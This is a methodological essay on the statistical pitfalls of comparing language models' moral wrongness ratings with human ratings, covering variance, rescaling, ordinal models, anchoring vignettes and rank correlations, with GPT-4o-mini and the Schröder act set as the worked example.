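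The spread between runs measures how evenly a model's probabilities are divided among the possible answers to one prompt. Abdurahman and colleagues compare it to asking the same participant a question repeatedly. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) adds that although runs in fresh contexts may be independent draws from one model's distribution of answers, they are not independent in the way different people's answers are. All the runs share the same training and parameters.

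The closest human counterpart to repeated runs of one model would be one person rating the lift door several times, ideally with no memory of the earlier ratings. Differences between people's ratings partly reflect this kind of inconsistency, because some people would give a different number if they took the survey again. But they also reflect lasting differences in what people think and how they use the scale, and repeated runs of one model contain no equivalent of these.

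### Wording, users and models

Other kinds of variation appear only when the researcher changes something besides the random draw, such as the wording of the act. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, took 4,678 contested situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and added an emotion to each. In one example, someone feels either joy or remorse while buying a pedigree puppy instead of adopting one from a shelter. Seven models rated every version from 1 (a clear moral violation) to 7 (entirely acceptable or praiseworthy).

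Qwen-3-8B, a small open model, had the largest average shifts, +1.21 points for positive emotions and −1.15 for negative ones. GPT-5.1 moved by only +0.12 and −0.24, and Gemini-3-Flash by −0.12 and −0.17. Ratings of some individual situations moved more than these averages. GPT-5.1's shifts under positive emotions had a standard deviation of 0.82 points, though some of that may be ordinary run-to-run variation.

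Saim and Jiang conclude that people don't show the same systematic shifts. Their evidence comes from four annotators who rated 100 situations. The annotators' ratings rose by an average of 0.20 with positive emotions and 0.25 with negative ones. Four people are too few to establish the conclusion, and their shift for positive emotions was larger than GPT-5.1's. An emotion can also be morally relevant. Remorse led the models to rate acts as more acceptable, and it might do the same for a person who took it as a sign that the narrator recognised the wrong.

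The user's apparent identity also affects ratings. In *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, the researchers wrote conversations in which the user appeared to have one of 20 jobs, such as judge, teacher or debt collector, but took no moral position. The user then asked how wrong one of ten acts seemed. The researchers ran each combination of job and act 30 times per model.

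Ratings of grave acts stayed near the top of the scale whatever the user's job, but ratings of more contestable acts varied widely. For breaking the law, the gap between the lowest and highest average ratings was 21.7 points out of 100 in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 36.2 in GPT-4.1-mini. For depriving someone of pleasure, it was 36.8 in GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini also rated breaking the law as worse than killing, especially when the user seemed to have a job enforcing rules, such as debt collector or casino pit boss.

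The study also separates variation between jobs from variation between runs. In GPT-4.1-mini, differences between jobs made up 73% of the variance in ratings of deceiving someone and 62% for breaking the law. The lowest share was 11%, for Gemini's ratings of killing, which is still above the roughly 3% expected by chance with 20 jobs and 30 runs each. Repeating a single conversation would have missed nearly three quarters of the variance in GPT-4.1-mini's deception ratings.

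These shifts can be as large as the gaps researchers want to explain. GPT-4o-mini's gap of 1.11 points on the lift door is 14% of the scale's length. The emotional cues moved Qwen-3-8B's ratings by up to 20% of that length and GPT-5.1's by up to 4%. The two most distant jobs differed by up to 37%.

None of this variation can simply stand in for differences between people. Random sampling reflects one system's uncertainty. Wording affects people's ratings too, but those differences come from the question rather than the person. Varying the user's job comes closer, but it shows how a model answers a debt collector, who might rate the act quite differently. Different models are at least different raters, but there are few of them and they have much in common. Only prompts that tell the model to answer as a particular kind of person are meant to reproduce human differences, and they can fail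 completely. When Park and colleagues gave text-davinci-003 a random combination of demographic details in each of 982 runs, the model still called pushing the man impermissible every time. Researchers have tried to estimate the spread of human ratings from token probabilities and from simulated respondents, but both methods need checking against real people's answers.

### How a small spread inflates a gap

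Psychologists often divide a difference between averages by a standard deviation to compare results from different scales. By a common convention, 0.5 is a medium difference and 0.8 a large one. For the lift door, the result depends almost entirely on whose standard deviation one uses.

| Divisor | Standard deviation | Gap of 1.11 points, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| People's ratings | 1.78 | 0.62 |
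| People and runs, pooled with equal weight | 1.27 | 0.88 |
| The model's runs | 0.19 | 5.8 |

The 0.62 means that the model is harsher than the average person by a bit more than half of the typical disagreement among people, which is well within the human range. The 5.8 means only that the gap is large compared with the model's inconsistency between runs, not that models and people hardly overlap. The pooled figure combines both kinds of variation, so it is hard to interpret.

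Pooling becomes worse when the formula weights each group by its size, as the usual one does. With about 187 people, the result is 0.64 for ten runs, 1.5 for 1,000 and 3.6 for 10,000. It grows because the model's small standard deviation gets more weight as runs are added, even though the model's ratings haven't changed.

The answer format can also change the model's standard deviation. GPT-4o-mini seems to have used decimals, which allowed its answers to cluster around −3.47. Whole-number answers with the same average would have to mix −4 with −3 or milder ratings, so their standard deviation would be at least 0.50. The gap would then be at most about 2.2 of the model's standard deviations instead of 5.8.

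A small spread can also hide that a model's ratings of different wrongs are closer together than people's. People rated the false rumour 0.78 points worse than the lift door, while GPT-4o-mini rated it only 0.38 points worse, about half the difference. But dividing each difference by the pooled standard deviation for that set of ratings gives 0.47 for people and 2.6 for the model, which makes the model look more than five times as sensitive to the distinction.

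The same inflation affects comparisons between experimental conditions. A Many Labs 2 study tested whether people see an expensive scarf as a more generous gift than a cheap coat, even when the coat costs more. The effect was 0.78 standard deviations in people and 9.25 in text-davinci-003. Almeida and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested how much more harshly people judge a decision when its outcome is bad. The largest human effect was 0.83, while the significant effects in models ranged from 1.43 to 5.97. They attribute the exaggeration only partly to reduced variance, and in some of their studies the models' differences in raw points were also larger.

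*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reviews larger-scale replications in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of published main effects. Models often produced larger effects than people did, and sometimes produced significant effects where the original study had found none. Some researchers therefore propose using models only to rank effects, for instance to pick the most promising of several interventions. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that such rankings are coarser than they appear, and that only comparison with human data can show by how much.

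### Why more runs do not help

More runs make a model's mean rating more precise, so even a trivial difference from the human mean can become statistically significant. Suppose a model's mean rating of the lift door were −2.38 instead of −3.47, only 0.02 points below the human mean of −2.36. With a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.19 and 1,000 runs, the standard error of the model's mean would be 0.19/√1000, or 0.006. In a test that treated the human mean as fixed, the gap would be more than three standard errors, which most journals would accept as significant.

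Part of the mistake is to treat the human average as fixed. The standard error of the gap should include both groups:

SE = √(1.78²/187 + 0.19²/n)

With ten runs it is 0.143, and with 10,000 it is 0.130. That 0.130 comes from the limited number of people, so more runs cannot reduce it. The real lift-door gap of 1.11 points is still far too large to be chance. But that result covers only one act, one prompt and one model, while the claim that models are harsher on minor wrongs is about acts, prompts and models in general.

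To generalise over acts, a researcher can average the runs for each act and treat the acts as the sample. The average gap of −1.11 points across the 14 wrongs in the Schröder set then has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.22. Treating the 140 runs as separate observations would shrink this to about ±0.06. Survey statisticians correct for such clustering with

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

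where N is the number of answers, m the number per act, and ρ the share of variance that lies between acts. For these wrongs ρ is about 0.92, so the 140 answers carry about as much information as 15 independent ones. Even the wider interval assumes that the 14 acts are a fair sample of wrongs, and none of them is very slight.

Prompts need the same treatment. In GPT-4.1-mini's ratings of deception, the user's job accounts for 73% of the variance. If a researcher wanted the average rating over many such jobs, an estimate from 600 runs with one job would typically be off by 0.85 of the total standard deviation. An estimate from one run with each of 20 jobs would typically be off by 0.22, about a quarter as much.

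Adding models helps less than it would if they were independent. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) argues that results from one model generalise safely only to that model, with the same settings and similarly chosen prompts, and that even different models are not independent of each other. Centaur, for example, is built on Llama-3.1, and the two models' ratings of the original acts in the Schröder set had a correlation of 1.00.

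*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) includes a survey of 132 people on 20 scenarios, and its statistical model has a separate baseline for each participant and each scenario. A comparison of language models and people could do the same for each act, prompt and language model, with runs nested inside them.

### What to report

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by giving the gap in scale points, dividing it only by the between-person spread, and calculating its uncertainty over acts, prompts and models instead of runs. They should report the run-to-run spread separately, along with the temperature, the number of runs and whether the model could answer in decimals. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) also recommends fixing the prompts and the analysis in advance and disclosing every variant tried, including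 abandoned ones.

Researchers should also report how they handled answers that were not plain numbers. In the study of users' jobs, the models hedged or refused in 102 of 12,000 conversations, mostly about contestable acts such as breaking the law. The team recovered a rating from 36 of the hedged replies, and these ratings were systematically milder than the rest. Dropping them would have made the models look slightly stricter on these contestable acts.

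## Putting model and human ratings on a common scale

If a model and a group of people use a scale differently, a researcher can convert one set of ratings into the other's units before comparing them. There are several ways to do this, and each assumes something about where the two already agree. For the 30 acts in the Schröder set, the result depends largely on that assumption. GPT-4o-mini can be anywhere from 1.1 points harsher than people on wrongs to no harsher at all, and it can even be more lenient than people about the lift door. Schröder and colleagues did not rescale their ratings, so the corrected figures for these acts are new calculations from their published means.

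### Standardising each rater's ratings

The simplest correction turns every rating into a distance from that rater's own average:

z = (rating − rater's mean) / (rater's standard deviation)

The mean and standard deviation are calculated across the acts in the set, so they don't reflect disagreement between people or variation between runs. Standardizing the ratings with them removes any shift or stretch of the scale, as a correlation does.

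Kello, Bruna and Thao (2025), in *Contextual assembly of lexical functions in large language models*, standardised ratings when they compared four models with people on 390 English words, rated for properties such as concreteness. They wanted to know whether newer models' ratings followed human ratings more closely than GPT-3.5's did. Standardising discards the levels of the ratings, but this does no harm here because the question is how well the two sets of ratings move together.

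Standardised ratings can't test whether a model is harsher in general, because standardising assumes that both raters' severity judgments have the same average and the same spread over the acts. If one rater sincerely thinks every act is two points worse than the other does, their z-scores are still identical. Standardised ratings can only show whether a model is harsher on some acts than on others, relative to its own average.

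Even this relative result depends on which acts are in the set. When ratings are standardized over all 30 acts, GPT-4o-mini is 0.20 standard deviations harsher than people on the pony and 0.21 milder on the shaken baby, and the average gap on the 14 wrongs is below 0.01. When they are standardized over the 14 wrongs alone, the average gap is zero by construction, and the model goes from harsher than people on the lift door to milder. The model's ratings of wrongs have a standard deviation of only 0.15, against 0.43 for people's averages, so dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the model's differences almost three times as much as people's. The lift door is 0.9 standard deviations milder than the average wrong for people and 2.5 for the model. The model therefore looks more lenient than people about the lift door, although it rated that act more than a point worse than they did.

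### Fitting a line

A researcher can also estimate the shift and stretch from anchor items, meaning acts on which it seems safe to assume that the raters agree. One fits a line to the anchor items by least squares,

model's rating = a + b × people's average rating,

and then undoes it for the acts under test:

corrected rating = (model's rating − a) / b.

This assumes that the model and people agree on how bad the anchor items are, and that the model uses the scale the same way for the tested acts as for the anchors. The table shows the gap between GPT-4o-mini's ratings and people's after three such corrections, in points on people's scale. Negative numbers mean the model is harsher.

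| Wrong | Raw gap | Line through all 30 acts | Stretch from the good acts | Line through the 14 wrongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whipped pony | −1.62 | −0.62 | −0.95 | +0.62 |
| Copied exam answers | −1.56 | −0.51 | −0.84 | −0.20 |
| Lift door | −1.11 | −0.13 | −0.46 | +1.58 |
| Marathon shortcut | −1.29 | −0.24 | −0.57 | +0.07 |
| False rumour | −0.71 | +0.35 | +0.02 | +0.45 |
| Shaken baby | −0.51 | +0.59 | +0.24 | +0.05 |
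| Average of all 14 wrongs | −1.11 | −0.05 | −0.39 | 0.00 |

Using all 30 acts as anchors gives a slope of about 1.30 and an intercept of about −0.24. Adjusting the model's ratings to undo that linear relationship nearly removes the average gap with human ratings. The adjusted ratings are still somewhat harsh for the milder wrongs but become lenient for the gravest. This pattern suggests, but does not establish, that the model mostly exaggerates and is also slightly stricter about small wrongs.

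The fit can't support that conclusion, because the wrongs being tested are among the acts used to fit the line. People's average ratings form two clusters, around +2.99 for the good acts and −2.75 for the wrongs. About 98% of the variance lies between the clusters, so the line has to pass close to the centre of each, and the average gap on wrongs ends up near zero however harshly the model rates them. Suppose a model matched people exactly on the good acts but rated every wrong a full point lower because it was actually harsher, and the scale had room for its ratings. The fitted slope would be 1.17, and the correction would reduce the average gap on wrongs from one point to less than 0.01.

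An artificial rater that draws no distinctions among wrongs produces the same pattern as the second column of gaps. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), a study of how closely models' survey answers match those of different groups of Europeans, included a made-up respondent that always answered at the exact centre of the scale. That respondent holds no position, so any pattern in its scores must come from response style. The equivalent here is a rater that gives −4 to every wrong and +4 to every good act. After the same correction, its average gap on wrongs is also −0.05, and it comes out 0.84 points harsh on the pony and 0.69 points lenient on the baby.

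Anchor items should therefore lie outside the tested set. The good acts are available, but they are too alike to determine both a shift and a stretch. A line fitted to them has a slope of −0.09, as if the model thought slightly less of better acts. One has to assume that there is no shift and divide the model's average for the good acts by people's, which gives a stretch of about 1.23. Undoing it leaves the model 0.39 points harsher than people on the average wrong. (Measured in the model's own stretched units, this is 0.48.)

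This estimate deserves more weight than the others in the table because the stretch is set without using the ratings of the wrongs. But it is probably too high. Leaving out the gift of the coat, which probably includes a stray answer, reduces it to 0.34. More seriously, the artificial rater would also come out 0.24 points harsher on this test, only because people place the good acts further from the midpoint than the wrongs. So more than half of the remaining harshness could come from giving near-endpoint answers on both sides of the scale. A rater who exaggerates praise also may not exaggerate blame by the same factor.

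The last column uses only the wrongs as anchors. Among them, the slope is 0.20, so when people rate one act a full point worse than another, the model rates it only 0.2 points worse on average. The model therefore compresses differences among wrongs, although it stretches differences over the whole set, where the slope is 1.30. Chance variation in who took part explains little of this compression, since correcting for it would raise the slope only to about 0.22.

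Undoing a slope of 0.2 multiplies every difference between the model's ratings by five, including differences that are just noise. This is why the model's rescaled rating of the lift door is 1.58 points milder than people's rating. Many researchers would instead predict people's averages from the model's ratings, which gives +0.24. The direction of the fit hardly matters across all 30 acts (−0.08 against −0.13), where the correlation is near 1, but among the wrongs alone it changes the result by more than a point.

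### Ordinal models with thresholds

A line treats the numbers on the scale as evenly spaced, so that the step from −4 to −3 is as large as the step from −1 to 0. Ordinal models make no such assumption. They suppose that each rater has an underlying judgment on a continuous scale, and that thresholds divide that scale into the available answers. In the most common version, called ordered probit,

P(rating ≤ k) = Φ((τₖ − μ) / σ).

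Here μ is the average underlying judgment of the act, σ is the spread of those judgments, τₖ is the threshold between answer k and the next answer up, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, looked at all the articles in three psychology journals that mentioned Likert scales, which typically run from "disagree" to "agree". Every article that analysed ordinal data treated the answers as evenly spaced numbers. Liddell and Kruschke showed that this can produce false effects, hide real ones and put two averages in the wrong order. Averaging several items, which many researchers rely on to reduce these problems, did not help.

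This error is especially likely because people's judgments vary more than a model's. Suppose both have an average underlying judgment of −3, with thresholds halfway between the whole numbers. The standard deviation is 2 for people's judgments and 0.2 for the model's. The model answers −3 nearly every time. About 40% of people answer −4, the lowest rating, even if their judgment is far below it, while more lenient people can use the rest of the scale. People's average rating is therefore −2.61, and the model looks 0.39 points harsher even though the average underlying judgments are the same.

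Something like this may have happened with the lift door. Fitting a normal curve cut off at −4 to people's mean of −2.36 and standard deviation of 1.78 gives an underlying average of roughly −2.9, with about a third of participants at the endpoint. The gap to the model's −3.47 would then be about 0.6 points instead of 1.11, even without correcting for stretch. But this assumes that people's judgments are normally distributed. For the shaken baby, the same calculation puts the underlying average below −10, because the curve has to include a few people who rated the act positively. The estimate is meaningless if those people misread the scale.

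Schröder and colleagues have put their individual ratings online, so researchers could fit a full ordinal model instead of working from means. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) provide a tutorial with free software. Researchers would first need to round the language model's decimal answers or rerun it with only whole numbers allowed.

All of this assumes that people and models share the same thresholds. If thresholds can differ between raters, we again can't distinguish harsher judgments from a different habit of using the scale, because the formula contains only the difference between a threshold and the average judgment.

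One approach is to take the severity of each item from human data and hold it fixed. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) does this for questionnaire items, using a Rasch scale, which places people and items on the same line. The paper also describes earlier work on a social-emotional questionnaire, in which model responses produced nearly identical thresholds for different items. For moral ratings, fixing every act at the severity people assign it would assume that the model agrees with them about every act, so the method would work well for studying scale use but could not test whether models are harsher.

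### Anchoring vignettes

King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, dealt with the same ambiguity in international surveys. Respondents rated how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, then rated several imaginary people on the same five-point scale. One, Moses, lacks clean drinking water, cannot vote and suffers in silence. Another, Alison, supports an opposition candidate who has promised to deal with the water and seems certain to win.

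Everyone reads the same vignette about Moses, so if two respondents rate him differently, they must be using the scale differently. King and colleagues therefore recode each respondent's self-rating by where it falls among their vignette ratings. With three vignettes, a self-rating below the lowest vignette rating becomes 1, one equal to the lowest becomes 2, one between the lowest and the middle becomes 3, and so on up to 7 for one above the highest.

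They tried this on 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico, shortly after Mexican voters had removed the ruling party in a free election. In the raw answers, the Chinese respondents reported having more say than the Mexican respondents. Recoding the answers reversed the order. About 40% of the Chinese respondents placed themselves below Moses.

The method depends on two assumptions. Response consistency means that each person uses the scale in the same way for the vignettes and for the question of interest. Vignette equivalence means that everyone perceives the same level of the quantity in a given vignette, apart from random error.

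King and colleagues also give a simpler version for continuous answers and two vignettes, modelled on earlier work by Aldrich and McKelvey on where voters place political candidates:

position = (y − z₁) / (z₂ − z₁).

Here y is the rating to be corrected, and z₁ and z₂ are the same rater's ratings of the vignettes. For the lift door, suppose z₁ is the rating of the shaken baby and z₂ that of the returned briefcase. People place the lift door 16% of the way from the baby to the briefcase, and GPT-4o-mini places it 7% of the way. After conversion back to people's scale, the model's rating is 0.65 points harsher than theirs. If the false rumour replaces the briefcase, the model's rating is 0.11 points milder. The model's ratings of the baby and the rumour are only 0.15 points apart, so tiny changes in either would change this result a great deal. Anchor items therefore need to have ratings that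 are well apart. *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* presents methods for evaluating and choosing vignettes in surveys.

Applying the method to moral ratings raises a harder problem, because the anchor items are themselves acts whose wrongness the rater has to judge. In the surveys, the vignettes described circumstances, and the researchers wanted to measure something separate, the respondents' own political influence. In a moral study, assuming vignette equivalence means assuming that the model and people agree on how wrong the anchor acts are, which is part of what a comparison of harshness is supposed to test. A model that really did judge everything more harshly than people do, including the anchors, would look normal after the correction.

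The method can still test the narrower claim that a model treats minor wrongs as relatively worse than people do, however harsh it is overall. If the anchors are a morally neutral act and several serious but not extreme wrongs, the claim holds when the model places minor wrongs closer to the serious ones than people do. Researchers would need other evidence, such as direct comparisons between acts, to justify assuming that the model and people agree on the anchors.

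Evidence from attitude surveys suggests that measuring a model's scale habits on unrelated questions cannot replace moral anchors. In *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), people gave extreme answers 27% of the time and GPT-5.4-mini only 2.4% of the time. The highest share among the study's "decision models" was 19.6%. The pattern is reversed in moral ratings, where models' answers cluster towards the ends of the scale. A correction estimated from such attitude items would therefore push the model's moral ratings further outwards and widen the gap with human ratings. The studies use different models and questions, so the comparison is not clean, but the results make it risky to assume response consistency across different kinds of question. They also count against the idea that models favour endpoints whatever the question.

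### Acts tied at the end of the scale

A correction formula that takes only the model's rating as input must give the same value to all acts that the model rated the same. GPT-4o-mini gave −4.00 to executing surrendering soldiers, eating pizza off a dead body and shaking a baby, but people's average ratings for these acts were −2.49, −2.82 and −3.49, respectively.

This ceiling effect also produces false leniency. After the correction based on all 30 acts, the lowest value the model can reach is −2.90. People rated six of the 14 wrongs below that, so the model looks lenient on all six even though it could not have rated them more harshly. The +0.59 for shaking a baby is therefore not evidence that the model is lenient about it.

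Researchers have to fix this before they collect data. They can test the scale on the model to check that the wrongs of interest don't cluster at an endpoint. They can also use a longer scale, or describe the endpoint as something worse than any act in the set. Allowing decimals helps only a little, since the model apparently used them here and still gave these three acts the same rating.

### When "especially on minor wrongs" depends on the scale

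If models are harsher than people, especially on minor wrongs, then the gap between their ratings depends on how serious the wrong is. This is a statistical interaction, and rescaling the ratings can make some interactions appear or disappear.

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that psychologists usually care about something they can't observe directly, such as memory, and have to infer it from something they can, such as the share of words recalled. The meaning of an interaction in the observed numbers depends on how the two are related. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give an everyday example. On a 100 km trip, raising your speed from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but raising it from 60 to 70 saves only about 14. Speed and time are both valid measures, even though equal increases in speed don't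 save equal amounts of time.

An interaction is removable if some monotone transformation, one that changes the spacing of the numbers but keeps their order, eliminates it. The lift door and the false rumour form a removable interaction. GPT-4o-mini rates the lift door −3.47 and people rate it −2.36, a gap of 1.11 points. For the rumour, the ratings are −3.85 and −3.14, a gap of 0.71, so in raw points the model seems especially strict about the smaller wrong. The pattern reverses if we compare the ratings as ratios of their distances from −4, the end of the scale. People's rating is 3.1 times as far from −4 as the model's for the lift door and 5.7 times as far for the rumour, so on this measure the model is especially strict about the graver wrong. The interaction disappears on any scale where the distance from −3.85 to −3.47 equals the distance from −3.14 to −2.36.

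There is no strong reason to prefer one of these scales. Moving from −3.85 to −3.47 may well take a larger change in judgment than moving the same distance near the middle, because raters run out of room near the end of the scale, but nobody knows how much larger. Domingue et al. (2022) found that linear models produce spurious interactions both when a scale cuts off extreme values and when its points are unevenly spaced. A moral wrongness scale probably has both problems. Liddell and Kruschke report the same kind of errors for interactions in ordinal data.

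Wagenmakers and colleagues stress that no monotone transformation can remove an interaction that crosses over. If models were harsher than people on small wrongs and milder on grave ones, no single monotone transformation applied to both sets of ratings would explain it. But models and people may each need their own transformation. A model that compressed its ratings into the middle of the range would produce the same crossover with no difference in judgment. Separate monotone transformations still can't change which of two acts each group rates as worse, which is the reason for comparing orders instead of numbers. People rate the false rumour as 0.65 points worse than executing surrendering soldiers, while the model rates the execution as worse, so no such transformation of either scale can make them agree on that pair.

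Researchers can sometimes determine how a rating scale is spaced by asking a second kind of question. Birnbaum (1974) studied how people combine adjectives into an impression of how likeable someone is, and found interactions that a change of scale could have removed. So he asked people to judge *differences* in likeableness. These judgments fitted a subtraction model, which supported the rating scale. When people then compared pairs of imaginary persons, each described by two adjectives, the order of their judgments was inconsistent with adding the adjectives' values. Birnbaum concluded that the interactions were real. To test whether equal steps on each rater's moral scale stand for equal steps in severity, researchers could ask people and models how much worse one wrong is than another, and check whether the answers fit the differences between their ratings.

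### The other acts on the list

A rating also depends on the acts around it. The psychologist Allen Parducci found in the 1960s that people rate the same misdeed as worse in a list of mild misdeeds than in a list of grave ones. His range-frequency theory explains such results as a compromise between two positions:

judgment = w × (position in the range) + (1 − w) × (position in the rank order).

Suppose an act has a severity of 4 and w is one half. In a mild list with severities of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the act is 75% of the way up both the range and the rank order, so a rater using a scale from 0 to 10 rates it 7.5. In a list with severities of 3, 4, 7, 8 and 9, it is 17% of the way up the range and 25% of the way up the rank order, so the same rater gives it about 2.1, even though their view of the act hasn't changed.

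This matters for the lift door because people rated it in the same survey as the shaken baby and the executed soldiers. If those severe cases made the lift door seem mild to people but affected the model less, the model would seem strict about small wrongs. In a survey of only small wrongs, people might rate the lift door much closer to the model's rating.

The models in the Schröder study also saw rated examples, which the human participants apparently did not. The team followed a 2023 study whose prompts are documented on the web page *gpt as participant*. According to that page, the 2023 researchers chose examples to calibrate the model's ratings and to cover the extremes of the scale. Part of the gap could therefore come from giving models and people different information about what the ends of the scale are for.

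The other items on a list can have a large effect on how a model rates each one, at least when the items are words. Kello and colleagues collected ten sets of ratings from each model, shuffling the 390 words into new lists of 78 each time. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the variation in a word's ratings by only about 18 to 25% for the OpenAI models and 4% for Google's Gemini. They concluded that most of the variation came from which other words were on the list. The models rated qualities like familiarity and humour, so the results don't show whether a model rates minor wrongs as milder when grave acts are on the same list.

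Comparison with a grave wrong doesn't always make people more lenient toward a minor one. *Reluctance to Downplay* reports seven experiments in which 6,075 American adults judged transgressions of different severity. People readily condemned the worse act more strongly when they judged it second, but when they judged it first, they distinguished less between the two acts and often condemned both equally. The researchers suggest that people don't want to seem to be playing down a wrong. This effect is the opposite of Parducci's, so the order of the acts may matter as well as the mix. It also shows that people, too, compress their ratings of different wrongs under some conditions.

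A direct test would place the same minor wrongs in two lists, one with other mild acts and one with grave acts, and give both lists to people and models in the same set of random orders. If the gap between human and model ratings of the minor wrongs depended strongly on the list, a single figure for how much harsher models are would mean little. Any anchor items would have to appear in the same lists as the tested acts, since a correction estimated in one list may not hold in another.

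## Comparing the order of wrongs instead of the numbers

Shifting all ratings up or down, or stretching them apart, doesn't change which of two acts a rater puts lower on the scale. Researchers can therefore remove both effects, without estimating them, by replacing ratings with ranks. They can then check whether models and people put wrongs in the same order, and whether models rank minor wrongs as more serious, relative to other wrongs, than people do.

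The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. One ranks the acts separately for each rater and calculates

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between an act's two ranks and n is the number of acts. The result is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, and it averages 0 when the orders are unrelated. Acts with the same rating share the average of the ranks they would have filled. In that case the formula is only approximate, and the exact value comes from applying the ordinary (Pearson) correlation to the ranks.

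### The order of 14 wrongs

In the Schröder set, GPT-4o-mini's ratings have a Pearson correlation with people's of .99 across all 30 acts, but .56 across the 14 wrongs. The Spearman correlation for the wrongs is .42. These are new calculations from the means that Schröder and colleagues published. In the table, rank 1 is the mildest wrong, and a positive number means the act ranks higher in the model's order than in people's.

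| Wrong | People's rank | GPT-4o-mini's rank | Places moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whipped a pony | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Copied exam answers | 2 | 3.5 | +1.5 |
| Broke a wounded combatant's hand to get information | 3 | 9 | +6 |
| Closed the lift door | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| Executed surrendering soldiers | 5 | 13 | +8 |
| Took a marathon shortcut | 6 | 3.5 | −2.5 |
| Set traps to kill stray cats | 7 | 10 | +3 |
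| Ate pizza off a dead body | 8 | 13 | +5 |
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him | 9 | 7.5 | −1.5 |
| Kept his wife from leaving home | 10 | 11 | +1 |
| Spent federal taxes on his own house | 11 | 6 | −5 |
| Started a false rumour | 12 | 5 | −7 |
| Left children in a car on a hot day | 13 | 7.5 | −5.5 |
| Shook a baby | 14 | 13 | −1 |

Three of the four acts that people rated mildest are also among the model's four mildest. The exception is the wounded combatant's hand, which is third mildest for people but ninth for the model. The lift door is fourth mildest for people and mildest for the model, so the model is lenient about it relative to the other wrongs. The false rumour moves from twelfth mildest for people to fifth for the model.

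The execution of surrendering soldiers changes rank the most, from fifth worst in people's ratings to tied for worst in the model's. People's ratings of this act also had the largest standard deviation of the 14, at 2.37, so a minority who excused killing in war may have pulled up the average while most people agreed with the model. Without this act, Spearman's coefficient rises to .52.

Ranking also gives tiny differences in the model's ratings the same weight as large ones. Twelve of its 14 average ratings lie between −3.80 and −4.00, and only those for the lift door and the pony clearly differ from the rest. Without those two, the Pearson correlation falls to .27 and the Spearman correlation to .16. Most of the agreement about order therefore comes from the model rating these two fairly mild wrongs as milder than the others.

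### Why the correlation falls within the wrongs

Some of the drop from .99 to .56 would have happened even if the model disagreed with people no more about wrongs than about other acts. A correlation depends on how large the disagreement is relative to the spread of the ratings. The same disagreement therefore lowers it more when the ratings are close together, an effect statisticians call restricted range.

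Suppose a model reproduces people's ratings apart from a random error with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. People's averages have a standard deviation of about 2.9 over the 30 acts, so the correlation would be 2.9/√(2.9² + 0.4²), or .99. Over the 14 wrongs, where the standard deviation is 0.43, the same error would give a correlation of .73. Because the correlation depends on the spread of people's ratings as well as the model's error, a researcher shouldn't directly compare correlations from sets with different spreads.

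Ranking all 30 acts doesn't avoid this problem. Spearman's coefficient for the whole set is .78, but a rater who gave −4 to every wrong and +4 to every good act would score .86. GPT-4o-mini scores lower because it distinguishes between acts within each group but puts many pairs in the opposite order from people, which lowers the coefficient more than tying them would. Among the 16 good acts, the coefficient is −.05.

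Ties at an endpoint also limit how high the coefficient can go. If people's ranks have no ties and t of the model's n ratings share one value, the highest possible value is

√(1 − (t³ − t)/(n³ − n)).

With three of 14 wrongs tied, as here, the ceiling is .996, so the ties do little harm. They do hide how the model would order those three acts by severity, and depending on that order, the coefficient would be anywhere from .38 to .46. With ten wrongs tied at −4, the ceiling would be .80. Rounding GPT-4o-mini's averages to whole numbers ties 13 of the 14 wrongs, which lowers the ceiling to .45 and the actual coefficient to .24. A researcher who got .24 from whole-number answers might conclude that the model ranks wrongs almost at random, when the scale was too coarse to show its ranking.

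### How much is chance in the human averages

When wrongs are ranked by people's average ratings, neighbouring wrongs are only 0.12 points apart on average. Each wrong's average rating varies by about that much depending on who happened to take part, so a new sample of people would reverse the order of many neighbouring pairs.

Sampling error in people's averages would not explain the whole disagreement. The variance of the 14 averages is about 0.203, and sampling error accounts for about 0.018 of it. The other 91% has a square root of .96, which is roughly the highest Pearson correlation that a rater in perfect agreement with people could expect. Correcting for this raises the model's correlation only from .56 to .59. The correction is probably a little too large, because the same people rated all the acts, and a sample that happened to be lenient would move all the averages together without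 changing their order.

Of the 91 pairs of wrongs, the model orders 56 as people do, reverses 30 and rates the two wrongs equally in five. In 12 of the 30 reversed pairs, people's averages are more than 0.37 points apart, which is about twice the standard error of such a difference. Nine of those 12 involve either the soldiers or the combatant's hand, so the clearest disagreements are mainly about violence in war, and few concern small everyday wrongs. In the 2023 comparison by Dillion's team, GPT-3.5 also judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did, so this may be a real difference in judgment that has lasted across models.

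People's order might also change for reasons other than sampling error. Six of these wrongs come from Clifford's 2015 vignettes, each rated by about 30 people. In the older ratings, the cat traps are the worst of the six, and the exam and the marathon tie for second. In the newer ones, the husband who confines his wife is the worst, and the exam and the marathon are milder than everything except the pony. On these six acts, Spearman's coefficient is .12 between the two groups of people and .93 between GPT-4o-mini and the newer group. Six acts are far too few for a firm conclusion, and the wording of the vignettes changed slightly between the studies. But .42 may not be unusually low by human standards, and researchers who want to call it low should include a second human sample.

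The correlation also depends on which acts happened to be tested. If we treat the 14 wrongs as a sample of all the wrongs that could have been tested, the 95% confidence interval for Spearman's coefficient runs from about −.16 to .79.

### Who decides which wrongs are minor

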